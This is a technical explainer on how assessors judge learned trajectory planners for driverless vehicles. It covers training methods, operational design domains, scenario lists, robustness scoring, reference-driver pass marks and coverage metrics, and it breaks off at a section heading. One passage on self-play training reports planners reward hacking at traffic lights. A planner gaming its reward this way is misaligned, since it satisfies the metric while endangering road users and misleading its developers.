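# Assessing the operational competence of learned trajectory planners

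## What a learned trajectory planner is and what an assessment has to decide

A trajectory planner is the part of an automated vehicle's software that works out where the vehicle should be, and how fast it should go, over the next few seconds. It sits between the perception software, which turns sensor readings into a picture of lanes and road users, and a controller, which turns the plan into steering and braking. For a long time engineers wrote planners by hand, as rules, cost functions and formulas, and *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) still described most existing planners that way. A learned trajectory planner instead gets its behaviour from training on recorded human driving or from practice in simulation. Vehicles with learned planners now carry passengers in several American cities without a driver. For each new city, road type or software version, somebody has to judge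 whether the planner is fit for use.

### Inputs, outputs and timing

Many planners take as input a map of the lanes, a route, and the position, speed and type of each road user that the perception software is tracking. *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (Niendorf and Agon, 2021) describes one that Woven Planet ran on public roads. A single neural network took in the perception output and the map and returned a trajectory, meaning a sequence of positions, velocities, accelerations, orientations and steering commands. End-to-end systems instead feed raw camera, lidar or radar data directly into the network.

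At a junction, turning left and turning right are both reasonable, and only the route determines which is correct. Software that predicts what other drivers will do can offer several likely futures, but a planner normally has to commit to one trajectory for the ego vehicle, the vehicle it drives.

At each timestep the planner issues a new plan based on the updated state of the world, so the ego vehicle's controller uses only the first part of each plan. According to the vendor blog Basenor, Tesla's network does this 36 times a second. The source is weak, but the order of magnitude is plausible. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h would move about 40 centimetres between plans, and a twenty-minute trip would take some 43,000 plans, each affecting the situation that the next has to deal with.

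### How a planner learns to drive

In imitation learning, training adjusts the network's parameters θ until its plans lie close to what human drivers did. In the simplest form it minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_{i,t}(\theta)-p_{i,t}\rVert^2$$

where p is the position that the human driver reached at future step t in recorded example i, and p̂ is the position in the plan. The formula has no term for collisions or right of way. The planner picks these up only as far as the recordings contain them. Niendorf and Agon's early versions cut across the inner lane boundary in turns and left the road; the team suspected that the training set held too few turns, added a dataset of turning, and the turns improved a good deal. More data is not always enough, though. Caesar and colleagues recount that the makers of ChauffeurNet, an earlier imitation-trained planner, found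 plain imitation inadequate for complex driving even with 30 million examples, and added artificially disturbed trajectories along with penalties for undesirable events. Good drivers seldom get into bad positions, so recordings hold few examples of getting out of them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) illustrates this with one planner design trained in two ways and started close to the road edge. The imitation-trained version steered too little and drifted off the road, while the version trained by self-play slowed down and returned to its lane. It is a single illustrative case and gives no failure rate.

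Reinforcement learning replaces the recordings with a simulator and a reward, a number that engineers define (for example, adding points for progress and subtracting them for a collision), and training looks for the behaviour that earns the highest expected total. In self-play, copies of the same network drive the other cars. The advantage, according to *TerraZero* (2026), is that the traffic improves along with the planner, so practice gets harder without anyone designing harder exercises. *DriveZero* (2026) had one network drive the ego vehicle and up to ten others at once, but this gave no consistent advantage over practice against a mixture of replayed and formula-driven traffic. What the planner learns depends on which behaviour the reward favours. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained planners on the map of a real city and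 found reward hacking at traffic lights, meaning that the planners collected reward in a way nobody intended. They also found that nothing in the set-up gave the planners a reason to stop at stop signs. A planner that has practised only with copies of itself may also adopt conventions that no human shares. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call these "alien driving conventions" and propose 30 minutes of human driving data as the remedy. *SPACeR* (2025) likewise counts divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. For an assessor, the problem is that two copies may negotiate a four-way stop perfectly in simulation by using a convention that a human driver would misread.

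Hybrids put a check around the learned part. Woven Planet's planner had a thin layer of rules that, for instance, made the car stop a minimum distance short of a red light if the network planned to stop closer. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described a larger version in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A learned model, trained partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, generates trajectories, and a separate layer on board the vehicle verifies them. A later Waymo post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), adds that this layer checks every plan against physical limits and traffic law and is itself "AI-based". A check that is partly learned needs its own assessment, because an assessor can't read it line by line like a coded one.

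### Learned planners on public roads in 2026

Waymo has the longest record. It reports more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026 (Waymo, 2026), and in October it opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla replaced its hand-written driving commands with an end-to-end network, first in city driving and then everywhere else by the end of September 2024. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Tesla had 42 registered autonomous vehicles in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November, and that Florida is the only other state it serves. Some of the newer vehicles are Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals. They took their first public riders in Austin in September and reached Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla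 Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). The British company Wayve (2026) announced robotaxi trials for 2026 and supervised software in consumer cars from 2027. It also claims to have driven in over 500 cities in one year "zero-shot", meaning without prior training on the place.

The companies disagree about how much of the driving to leave to one network. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar. Axios points out that a high bar benefits the company with the longest head start. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the two approaches differ less than is commonly believed, since Waymo itself has published EMMA, a research model that plans trajectories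 from raw camera data. An assessor does not need to settle this dispute, because a trained network proposes the trajectory in both designs.

### Coded and learned behaviour

In a rule-based planner, an engineer can point to the lines of code that implement the requirement to yield to a pedestrian on a crosswalk: a condition that tests whether a pedestrian is inside the crosswalk area, a distance threshold, and a braking command. A reviewer can read those lines and see which facts enter the decision and which do not, such as the colour of the pedestrian's coat. One passed test therefore covers many cases, because every case that takes the same branch of the code is handled the same way. Real rule-based planners are somewhat harder to assess than this example suggests, because large rule sets interact in ways their authors did not foresee. Understanding AI also reports that Tesla gave up its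 coded planner after finding human values very hard to codify.

A learned planner has no line of code that implements "yield". The network may brake at a crosswalk because of the pedestrian, because the drivers in the recordings slowed at all crosswalks, or because the car in front has braked. Any of the three would pass a crosswalk test, but only the first would protect a pedestrian who steps out between crosswalks on an empty road. So a pass with a pedestrian coming from the right in daylight is evidence about one coming from the left at dusk only if we have reason to expect the planner to treat the two alike. One such reason would be that the training data contains many examples of both situations. Another would be a test showing that the braking stops when the pedestrian is removed from the input and everything else stays the same. Much of the work of assessment is finding out whether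 such reasons exist.

Learned planners are also repaired differently from coded rules, which an engineer corrects in one place. Woven Planet corrected its planner's turns by adding data and retraining, which changes the whole network and can change behaviour in situations unrelated to turning. Niendorf and Agon's team retrained and re-evaluated on a regular schedule, partly to catch such regressions.

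### A planner from Singapore, proposed for Boston

In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on the Singapore part of nuPlan, a public collection of 1,500 hours of human driving from four cities, and evaluated it on the Boston part. Their competence score, computed from the training data, correlated only weakly with the planner's errors. The experiment used only recordings. Suppose, as a test case, that an operator proposes this planner for driverless service in Boston. Singapore drives on the left, so the turn across oncoming traffic is a right turn there and a left turn in Boston. Caesar and colleagues also single out double parking as a habit of Boston drivers.

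The assessor begins with the *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. For Boston, the ODD might be surface streets inside the city limits with speed limits up to 30 mph, day and night, in rain but not snow. A *scene* is the road layout, the road users and their relations at one instant. For example, a delivery van is double-parked in the ego vehicle's lane, an oncoming car is 40 metres away, and a cyclist is close behind. A *scenario* is how the scene develops over several seconds. In this example, the ego vehicle slows, the oncoming car passes, the cyclist overtakes, and the ego vehicle pulls out around the van.

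*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Left turns across oncoming traffic are an example here, because the Singapore recordings contain no right-hand traffic. The planner's own mistakes can also cause a shift, as with the car at the road edge.

An *open-loop test* compares the plan with what the recorded driver did and never executes it. If the driver behind the van pulled out at once and was 2, 6 and 12 metres further on after one, two and three seconds, while the planner proposes to stand still, the average error is 6.7 metres. The planner scores poorly even though waiting may have been safe. Caesar and colleagues object to distance measures for this reason, because merging now and merging later can both be right. Open-loop testing also cannot detect errors that build up, since the next test frame comes from the recording whatever the planner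 proposed.

In a *closed-loop test*, the simulator moves the ego vehicle along its plan, and the planner then produces the next one. The other road users may still replay their recorded movements. If the ego vehicle waits behind the van, the recorded cyclist may ride into it, because that space was empty by then in the recording. Caesar and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation to this artefact. *Reactive traffic*, simulated road users that respond to the ego vehicle, removes this fault but requires a model of human behaviour that somebody has to validate. Waymo uses "open-loop simulation" for replayed traffic that ignores the ego vehicle, whereas nuPlan classes the same setup as closed-loop but non-reactive whenever the plan is executed.

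### Average score, competences and acceptable risk

Assessing a planner involves three separate questions: how well it scores on average, which competences it has, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable for a given ODD. Discussions of automated driving often answer one of them with evidence about another. The answers can differ widely, as they did for Waymo in 2026. By Waymo's own analysis, its vehicles in five metropolitan areas had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse. The California Department of Motor Vehicles still barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 as an "imminent hazard".

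The grounds were specific. On 5 November three Waymo taxis drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101, and a day later another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to the Associated Press report in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that similar failures in April and May had already led to a recall of nearly 3,900 vehicles. Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. If so, they would not have moved its crash statistics at all, so the excellent average and the missing competence are quite compatible. (The reports concern the driving software as a whole, and the fault may lie in perception or mapping as easily as in the planner.)

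The regulator's order also treats risk as dependent on the ODD, because it bars Waymo's software from freeways but allows the same software on surface streets. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and that service on surface streets continues.

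Suppose the planner in the Boston proposal passes 990 of 1,000 simulated scenarios, an average of 99%. The ten failures might be scattered across the set, or they might be the only ten left turns across oncoming traffic. In the second case, the planner lacks a competence that driving in Boston requires many times an hour. Whether that rules out release depends on how often the turn would come up, how severe the crashes would be, what level of harm the authority accepts, and whether the operator can confine the service to routes without such turns. Confining the routes would shrink the ODD and might make the planner acceptable without any change to the network.

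Passing every test does not establish that a planner is competent, because the test set contains only the situations somebody thought to include. In May 2026, floodwater washed a Waymo vehicle off a road in San Antonio, and the company recalled vehicles in response. Texas Public Radio reports that by October the company said it had fixed the problem. A Boston assessor whose ODD includes rain would have to decide whether it also includes flooded streets.

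## Listing the competences the domain requires and the scenarios that test them

Whether flooded streets belong in the Boston tests depends on what the operator means by "rain but not snow". ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), gives operators a common taxonomy and format for describing an ODD. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), written for the American road-safety agency NHTSA, sorts the conditions under six headings: physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. It gives rain as an example of a condition that is hard to bound, because rain ranges from light to heavy without a natural break. An assessor can test an ODD entry only if it includes numbers, for instance rain up to 8 mm an hour and standing water up to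 5 cm deep.

That entry puts a flooded street outside the ODD, but the assessment still includes it because the vehicle has to notice the water and stop. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. A proposed explanation of those rules, listed by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, allows assessors to choose confirmatory tests within the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

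### From conditions to competences

To list the competences a planner needs, the assessor must know how people drive, ride and walk in the place, as well as what its roads and weather are like. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that the Warwick engineering group WMG pointed out, during the drafting of guidance for the UN rules, that an ODD contains no definition of traffic behaviour. For example, two cities can have the same lane widths, speed limits and rainfall while drivers double-park in only one of them.

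An assessment can start from published lists of competences. The US Department of Transportation recommended that automated vehicles demonstrate at least 28 core competencies, and Waymo's *Handling the Everyday Tasks of Driving* describes how the company expanded this list and tests thousands of scenario variations. Thorn and colleagues divide the behaviours into tactical manoeuvres, such as following a lane or turning, and responses to objects and events, which include emergency vehicles and construction zones. These last two are the competences that California found missing in Waymo's freeway driving. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry body, published an elemental set of behaviours with a method for deriving metrics from them. AVSC (2021) claims only that such an assessment gives a "directional indication" of safety. The American list may change again, since NHTSA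 opened a docket in July 2026 on new guidance that would include a chapter on behavioural competencies.

For Boston, the first rows of the list might look like this.

| Feature of the domain | Competence | Scenario category |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions without a left-turn arrow | Yield to oncoming traffic, then clear the junction | Left turn across oncoming traffic |
| Double parking | Pass a stopped vehicle by using the opposing lane | Blocked lane |
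| Streets with several lanes | Restore a safe gap when a car moves in ahead | Cut-in |
| Roadworks | Follow a temporary layout or a person directing traffic | Work zone |

Thorn and colleagues propose extending such a list with a matrix whose four dimensions are the manoeuvre, the ODD elements, the required response to objects and events, and the failure mode. One cell for Boston would be a left turn at night in rain, with an oncoming car, a pedestrian on the far crosswalk, and one failed lidar. Most cells are less unusual, and many are impossible or irrelevant, so someone has to remove them. Each deletion is a judgement that the assessor should record with its reason.

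The list should also include other road users' mistakes. DGITM (2023), a directorate of the French transport ministry, wants it to cover reasonably foreseeable unsafe behaviour, such as a wrong-way driver or a pedestrian who crosses suddenly, but does not require the system to avoid every resulting collision. Existing lists tend to have too few road users per scenario. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* found that the scenarios in the EU's regulation centred on the ego vehicle and one other, and added vehicles that hide a third road user or block the manoeuvre, as the double-parked van in Boston does in both respects.

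### From categories to concrete tests

A scenario category such as "cut-in" is a description in words, which *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) calls a functional scenario. The paper calls the next level, which has parameters with ranges, a logical scenario. Choosing one value from each range gives a concrete scenario that a simulator can run.

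UNECE, the UN commission behind these vehicle rules, lists parameters for a cut-in in its Regulation 157. They include the starting speeds of both cars, the distances between them along and across the road, and the speed of the sideways movement. Ten values for each of these five parameters give 100,000 concrete cut-ins, before the assessor varies light, rain or road surface. The coverage measures below therefore count categories and conditions instead of concrete scenarios.

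The ranges usually come from recorded traffic. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) used 414,770 cut-ins from a University of Michigan driving programme to derive how often each combination of gap and closing speed occurs. It describes a cut-in by these two parameters alone, which do not distinguish a car that drifts across from one that swerves, or show whether the car brakes after arriving. A planner may handle some of these cases and fail others. Recorded ranges also end at the most extreme event that the recording vehicles happened to meet. An assessor can widen them to the physical limits and mark which tests lie beyond the data. The assessor would also need to check the Michigan frequencies before applying them to city streets in Boston.

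### Responding to a cut-in as a measurable criterion

"Responds safely to a cut-in" is too vague to score. *Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a gap or a speed. Its two main operators are G, "at every moment in the interval", and F, "at some moment in the interval". Suppose the assessor requires that, after another car enters the lane ahead, the gap d stays above 2 metres for five seconds, and that within those five seconds the headway h reaches more than 1 second. (Headway is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed.) In the logic this reads

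$$\varphi = G_{[0,5]}(d>2)\;\wedge\;F_{[0,5]}(h>1)$$

with time counted from the moment of the cut-in. Both thresholds are the assessor's choice and need a justification of their own.

A plain yes or no discards useful information, so the logic has a second reading that returns a number, the *robustness* ρ. It is positive when the vehicle meets the rule and negative when it breaks it, and its size is the margin:

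$$\rho(x>c,\,t)=x(t)-c \qquad \rho(\varphi\wedge\psi,\,t)=\min\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\big)$$

$$\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t)=\min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t') \qquad \rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t)=\max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')$$

A requirement that must hold "at every moment" is scored by its worst value over time, and one that must hold "at some moment" is scored by its best. In one example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h when a car doing 40 km/h cuts in 11 metres ahead. The planner reacts after half a second, brakes at 4 m/s² until the speeds match, and then slows very gently.

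| Seconds after the cut-in | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Headway (s) | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The smallest gap is 4.4 metres, so the first half of the rule has a robustness of +2.4 metres. The largest headway is 0.71 seconds, so the second half has a robustness of −0.29 seconds. Metres and seconds can't be compared, so the usual fix is to divide each margin by its threshold before taking the minimum. This gives +1.2 and −0.29, so the whole rule scores −0.29. The planner avoided the collision comfortably but then followed too closely, which is a different defect from braking late and probably has a different cause in the training data.

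The number has some traps. It reflects only the worst or best instant, so a headway that is short for half a second and one that is short for five can score the same. Scaling by thresholds also decides which defect dominates the total. The trap that matters most in simulation concerns tests where nothing happens. Written out in full, the rule begins "whenever a car cuts in", and a run without a cut-in satisfies it automatically. If the planner dawdles, so that the scripted car passes and stays in its own lane, the test records a pass for a competence that the planner never exercised. The assessor should count how many runs contained the event and compute the pass rate from those alone. (Search methods can also use robustness to steer towards failures, a use that comes up again under searching for failures.)

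### Setting the pass mark with a reference driver

Some cut-ins leave too little room for any driver to avoid a collision, so crashing in one does not show that a planner is incompetent. A *reference-driver model* identifies the avoidable collisions by simulating a competent human driver in the same scenario. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the planner must avoid it too.

The best-known example is in UN Regulation 157, which has governed automated lane keeping on motorways since January 2021. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records. An annex covers three kinds of disturbance: a cut-in, a car ahead that leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, and sudden braking ahead. It uses two driver models to divide each kind into preventable and unpreventable cases.

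One model, described in UNECE's text, simulates a driver who can only brake. The driver recognises a cut-in once the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that car's lane, and sees a danger only if the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds. Perceiving the risk takes 0.4 seconds, and starting to brake takes another 0.75 seconds. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s².

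The same two cars, at 60 and 40 km/h, close at 5.6 metres per second. The model driver loses 6.4 metres of the gap before braking starts, 2.9 metres while the braking force builds up, and 0.7 metres until the speeds match, 10 metres in all. A cut-in with 11 metres between the cars is therefore preventable, and a planner that crashes in it fails. At 8 metres the model driver crashes too, so under the regulation's guidance the case would count as unpreventable.

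With the same brakes as the reference driver and a total delay of 0.2 seconds, a planner would need only about 4.7 metres to avoid the collision. Between 4.7 and 10 metres, the collision is avoidable because a feasible response prevents it, even though the reference driver cannot. UNECE likewise notes that automated systems may prevent some of the "unpreventable" cases. An assessor who reports only the human pass mark would miss a planner that crashes at 9 metres when its own hardware allows it to stop, and reporting both limits takes little extra work.

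The other model anticipates. It checks whether the neighbouring car will arrive in the lane before the ego vehicle has gone past it:

$$\frac{d_{lat}}{v_{lat}} < \frac{d_{lon}+L_{ego}+L_{other}}{v_{ego}-v_{other}}+0.1$$

Here d is distance, v is speed and L is vehicle length, with distances and speeds measured sideways on the left of the inequality and along the road on the right. If the other car is 1.2 metres to the side and moves across at 0.8 m/s, it arrives in 1.5 seconds. The ego vehicle is 11 metres behind and has two car lengths of 4.5 metres each to clear, so it would need 3.6 seconds to pass. Since 1.5 is less than 3.6 + 0.1, the model flags a risk while the other car is still outside the lane. It then compares the gap with two computed distances, one long enough for comfortable braking and a shorter one that would need the hardest braking. Between the two, it brakes proportionally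 harder as the gap gets shorter. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes this fuzzy safety model as an account of defensive driving, in which people brake gently early to avoid braking harshly later.

Because the anticipating model starts earlier, the two models can give different results on whether a given cut-in was preventable. The pass mark therefore depends on which simulated human the assessor picks, and the report should name it. Neither model covers most of the Boston list, because the annex deals with three motorway disturbances and not with left turns, cyclists or double-parked vans. For those, the assessor has to build a reference or write behavioural rules. The 2026 UN regulation leaves that choice open, requiring only a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. A draft clarification in GlobalAutoRegs'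 *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general, technology-neutral comparator and presumes no single approach to be better. A British proposal in May named reference-driver models and behaviour-based approaches as two possibilities. Manufacturers would have to explain how they determine and apply the competent and careful driver concept, so assessors should expect to review that explanation as well as the test results.

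### Measuring how much the scenarios cover

Once the categories and criteria are set, the assessor needs to know whether the collected scenarios are enough. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) separate this into whether the scenarios cover the ODD and whether the categories cover what is in the driving data.

For the ODD they count tags, the labels for conditions present in a scenario. An operator who describes the ODD according to ISO 34503 can take matching tags from a companion standard, ISO 34504. Let 𝓛 be the set of tags, 𝓒 the set of scenario categories, and N(L, C) the number of collected scenarios of category C that carry tag L. If the assessor wants at least n scenarios for every pair, then

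$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{Tag}}(n)=\frac{\sum_{C\in\mathcal{C}}\sum_{L\in\mathcal{L}}\min\big(N(L,C),\,n\big)}{n\times|\mathcal{C}|\times|\mathcal{L}|}$$

The minimum prevents a surplus in one pair from making up for a shortage in another. For example, with two categories (cut-in and left turn across oncoming traffic), two tags (night and rain) and n = 10, a database might hold 25 cut-ins at night, 4 cut-ins in rain, 10 left turns at night and no left turns in rain. The capped counts are 10, 4, 10 and 0, for a total of 24. The maximum is 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, so coverage is 24/40 = 0.6. Uncapped counts would give 39 out of 40, and the database would look nearly complete.

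Two further measures address the data. Let 𝓣 be the set of all recorded time instants and M(t) the number of scenarios in progress at time t. Time-based coverage is

$$\text{Coverage}_{T}(n)=\frac{1}{n\,|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\min\big(n,\,M(t)\big)$$

and with n = 1 it is simply the share of the recording that falls into at least one category. Actor-based coverage asks the same about road users. With 𝓐 the set of relevant ones, for example everyone who came within 50 metres, and 𝓑 the set of those who take part in at least one scenario,

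$$\text{Coverage}_{A}(\mathcal{A})=\frac{|\mathcal{A}\cap\mathcal{B}|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

A road user can count as covered here because of a scenario far away, and then come close without being part of any. A stricter version therefore checks each relevant road user a over the set 𝓣ₐ of moments when that road user was relevant, with K(a, t) the number of scenarios that include a at time t. It takes the share sₐ of those moments in which a was part of at least one scenario, and averages the shares:

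$$s_a=\frac{|\{t\in\mathcal{T}_a : K(a,t)\geq 1\}|}{|\mathcal{T}_a|}\qquad \text{Coverage}_{AT}(\mathcal{A})=\frac{\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}s_a}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

De Gelder and colleagues tried all four on HighD, a set of vehicle trajectories that drones recorded at six places on German motorways. They treated each vehicle as the ego vehicle, which gave 109,986 data sets. They searched these automatically for ten scenario categories, from "leading vehicle cruising" (102,308 cases) to "merging into an occupied lane" (819). They used 18 tags for the type, position, relative speed and activity of the surrounding vehicles.

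Tag coverage was complete at n = 10. At n = 100, the published counts give a coverage of 96.6%, with only nine of the 180 pairs below target. Eight of those nine are in the two categories where the ego vehicle changes lane. The database contains only 13 merges into an occupied lane during which another vehicle moved left, and 15 during which one moved right. Two vehicles changing lane at once is an obvious way to crash, but the 96.6% average does not show how few examples the database has. An assessor should therefore report the lowest pairs next to the average.

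Time-based coverage was less reassuring, as about 25% of the time instants fell into no category. At those instants, no vehicle was doing anything the ten categories describe, or there was no other vehicle at all. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" raised coverage to 100%. The addition is reasonable, because driving with a clear lane ahead is part of driving, but it covers a quarter of the recording with a label that only records the absence of a leading vehicle. De Gelder and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, just two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would give complete time coverage, yet the scenarios could still miss what a relevant vehicle did.

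So 100% coverage is always relative to the list of categories. Actor-based coverage was complete for vehicles in the ego vehicle's own lane within 10 metres ahead, but fell as the area widened. Part of the gap came from traffic jams, where the car in front of the leading car can be 15 metres away and no category gives it a main role. Coverage was much lower once the area included vehicles behind, which few of the categories include. Tests built from those ten categories would provide little evidence of how a planner responds to a motorcyclist approaching from behind.

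False scenario detections raise time and actor coverage, and missed detections lower it. Coverage of 100% is not always worth pursuing, since some pairs hardly occur, such as a cut-in on a single-lane road. De Gelder and colleagues leave to future work how much coverage is sufficient. They also note that adding rare categories describes the data better but makes it harder to collect n examples of each category. These coverage measures apply to scenarios collected for testing, and the planner's training set needs a separate check.

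### Estimating what the list lacks

No formula above can detect a category that nobody thought of, and Zhang and colleagues know of no method that defines an ODD completely. Statistics offers a partial way round, developed for ecologists who want to know how many species they have not yet seen. If N observations contain f₁ kinds that appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation is of an unseen kind is

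$$P_{\text{new}}\approx\frac{f_1}{N}$$

and if f₂ kinds appeared exactly twice, Chao's estimator gives f₁²/(2f₂) as a lower bound on the number of kinds still missing. Suppose test drives in Boston yield 2,000 scenarios of 60 types, of which 12 appeared once and 6 twice. The chance that the next scenario is of a new type is then about 12/2,000, or 0.6%, and at least 12 types are missing. A vehicle that meets 100 scenarios an hour would run into a new type roughly every 100 minutes, which would be a strong argument for more driving before release.

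The same estimator fails on the HighD categories. The rarest category has 819 cases, so f₁ is zero and the estimated chance of something new is zero, although a quarter of the recording fitted no category. The estimator works only if the observer recognises a new kind of scenario on first sight, which software that searches for ten predefined patterns cannot do. The types have to be derived from the data. In *Efficient Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems through Virtual Testing*, Wagner does this by measuring the distance between recorded scenarios and clustering similar ones. The number of types then depends on how finely the analyst divides the clusters. Because finer clusters produce more types seen only once, the estimate of what is missing also depends on this choice and is best repeated at several settings.

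De Gelder and colleagues reviewed some related proposals in 2024. Hauer and colleagues estimated in 2019 how many scenario types a test campaign had not addressed. Hartjen and colleagues counted the distinct sequences of manoeuvres in a recording. The growth of this count shows whether more driving still turns up new sequences, but the count cannot be converted to a percentage without a known total. Other groups asked how much the estimated distribution of a parameter would still change with additional data. Completeness in the narrower sense means that the recordings contain the details that matter, such as the path of a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Glasmacher and colleagues proposed an argument-based method for assessing this, but there was no metric for it as of the 2024 review.

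All the statistical estimates assume that the recordings are a fair sample of future driving. Estimates from Singapore recordings would not cover Boston, and test drives from a dry summer contain no flooded streets, even if their f₁ is reassuring. The assessor has to rely on crash reports, recalls and experience from other cities for such events. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) also lists feedback from vehicles in service as a source for generating scenarios.

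### Why code coverage does not carry over

An older measure from software testing is the share of a program's lines, branches or paths that the tests have executed. It is useful for a rule-based planner. If no test has run the branch for a stopped school bus, the coverage report shows it, and the tester knows what to add. A typical neural network has no such branch, because it computes every plan with the same sequence of multiplications and additions. Only the numbers differ between an empty road and a crowded junction, so a single run on the empty road can execute all of the network's code.

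Pei, Cao and colleagues therefore proposed *neuron coverage* in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron is one of the small computing units of a network, and it counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input:

$$NC=\frac{|\{\text{neurons whose output exceeds the threshold for some test input}\}|}{|\{\text{all neurons}\}|}$$

In their comparison, ten randomly chosen inputs executed all of the code in each network but activated no more than about a third of the neurons. Neuron coverage can therefore differ between test sets that all reach full code coverage. Tian, Pei and colleagues applied it to driving in *DeepTest* (2018). They altered camera images with effects such as rain and fog, kept the alterations that raised neuron coverage, and found thousands of wrong steering outputs in three networks from a public self-driving competition. This shows that altered images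 expose errors, but not that neuron coverage was responsible for finding them.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the assumption in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) by generating test sets designed to raise neuron coverage. The sets with higher coverage found fewer defects, their inputs were less natural, and their outputs were more skewed towards particular values. One plausible reason is that a strange input can activate rarely used neurons without resembling anything a network meets in use. Neurons also have no fixed connection to entries on the competence list, so reporting 95% neuron coverage for the Boston planner does not show that it was tested on a left turn across oncoming traffic.

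## Checking what the training data contained

Before relying on a passed test in slightly different conditions, the assessor has to find out what the training data contained. Braat and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposed checking this with a competence score for each scene, which rises with the number of similar scenes in the training data and falls with the scene's complexity. They tested the score on the Singapore-trained planner that serves as the Boston test case.

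### Turning recordings into counts

The method first converts each scene into a *knowledge graph*, a network whose nodes represent things and whose links represent the relations between them. Braat and colleagues took a snapshot of the nuPlan recordings every half second and kept the road elements whose centres lay within 50 metres of the ego vehicle. They cut lanes into segments of at most 10 metres and linked each segment to the next, to its lane markings and to any crosswalk. Inside a junction, connector nodes link each lane to the lanes a driver may reach from it. They assigned each road user to the lane segment it overlaps most and stored the road user's type, speed, size and distance in its node. This version of the graph has no traffic lights, stop lines or signs.

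A database query then searches the graph for nine patterns, which the paper calls sub-scenes. "Straight road", for example, is any lane node linked to another lane node.

| Sub-scene | Singapore | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 116,838 | 50,826 |
| Approaching an intersection | 108,818 | 47,256 |
| On an intersection | 114,956 | 44,614 |
| Vehicle behind | 32,714 | 32,568 |
| Vehicle ahead | 19,539 | 24,571 |
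| Approaching a pedestrian crossing | 5,149 | 11,173 |
| Entering a roundabout | 130 | 104 |
| Leaving a roundabout | 91 | 65 |
| On a roundabout | 287 | 50 |

These counts come from 179,144 scenes in Singapore and 72,480 in Boston. At two scenes a second, that is about 25 hours of driving in Singapore and 10 in Boston, while the recordings for each city total around 120 hours. An assessor repeating the audit should check that the counted recordings are the ones the planner trained on.

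The counts also overstate how varied the data is, because neighbouring scenes are nearly identical. The roundabout rows add up to 508 in Singapore and 219 in Boston, but the 287 Singapore scenes on a roundabout amount to only 144 seconds of driving, or about 14 trips if each takes ten seconds. For rare situations, an assessor learns more from the number of separate encounters than from the number of scenes.

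Some scenes match no pattern. Braat and colleagues label these "unknown". There are 5,457 in Singapore (3.0%) and 1,618 in Boston (2.2%). In the example they show, the ego vehicle appears to be in a parking lot.

### Scoring a scene

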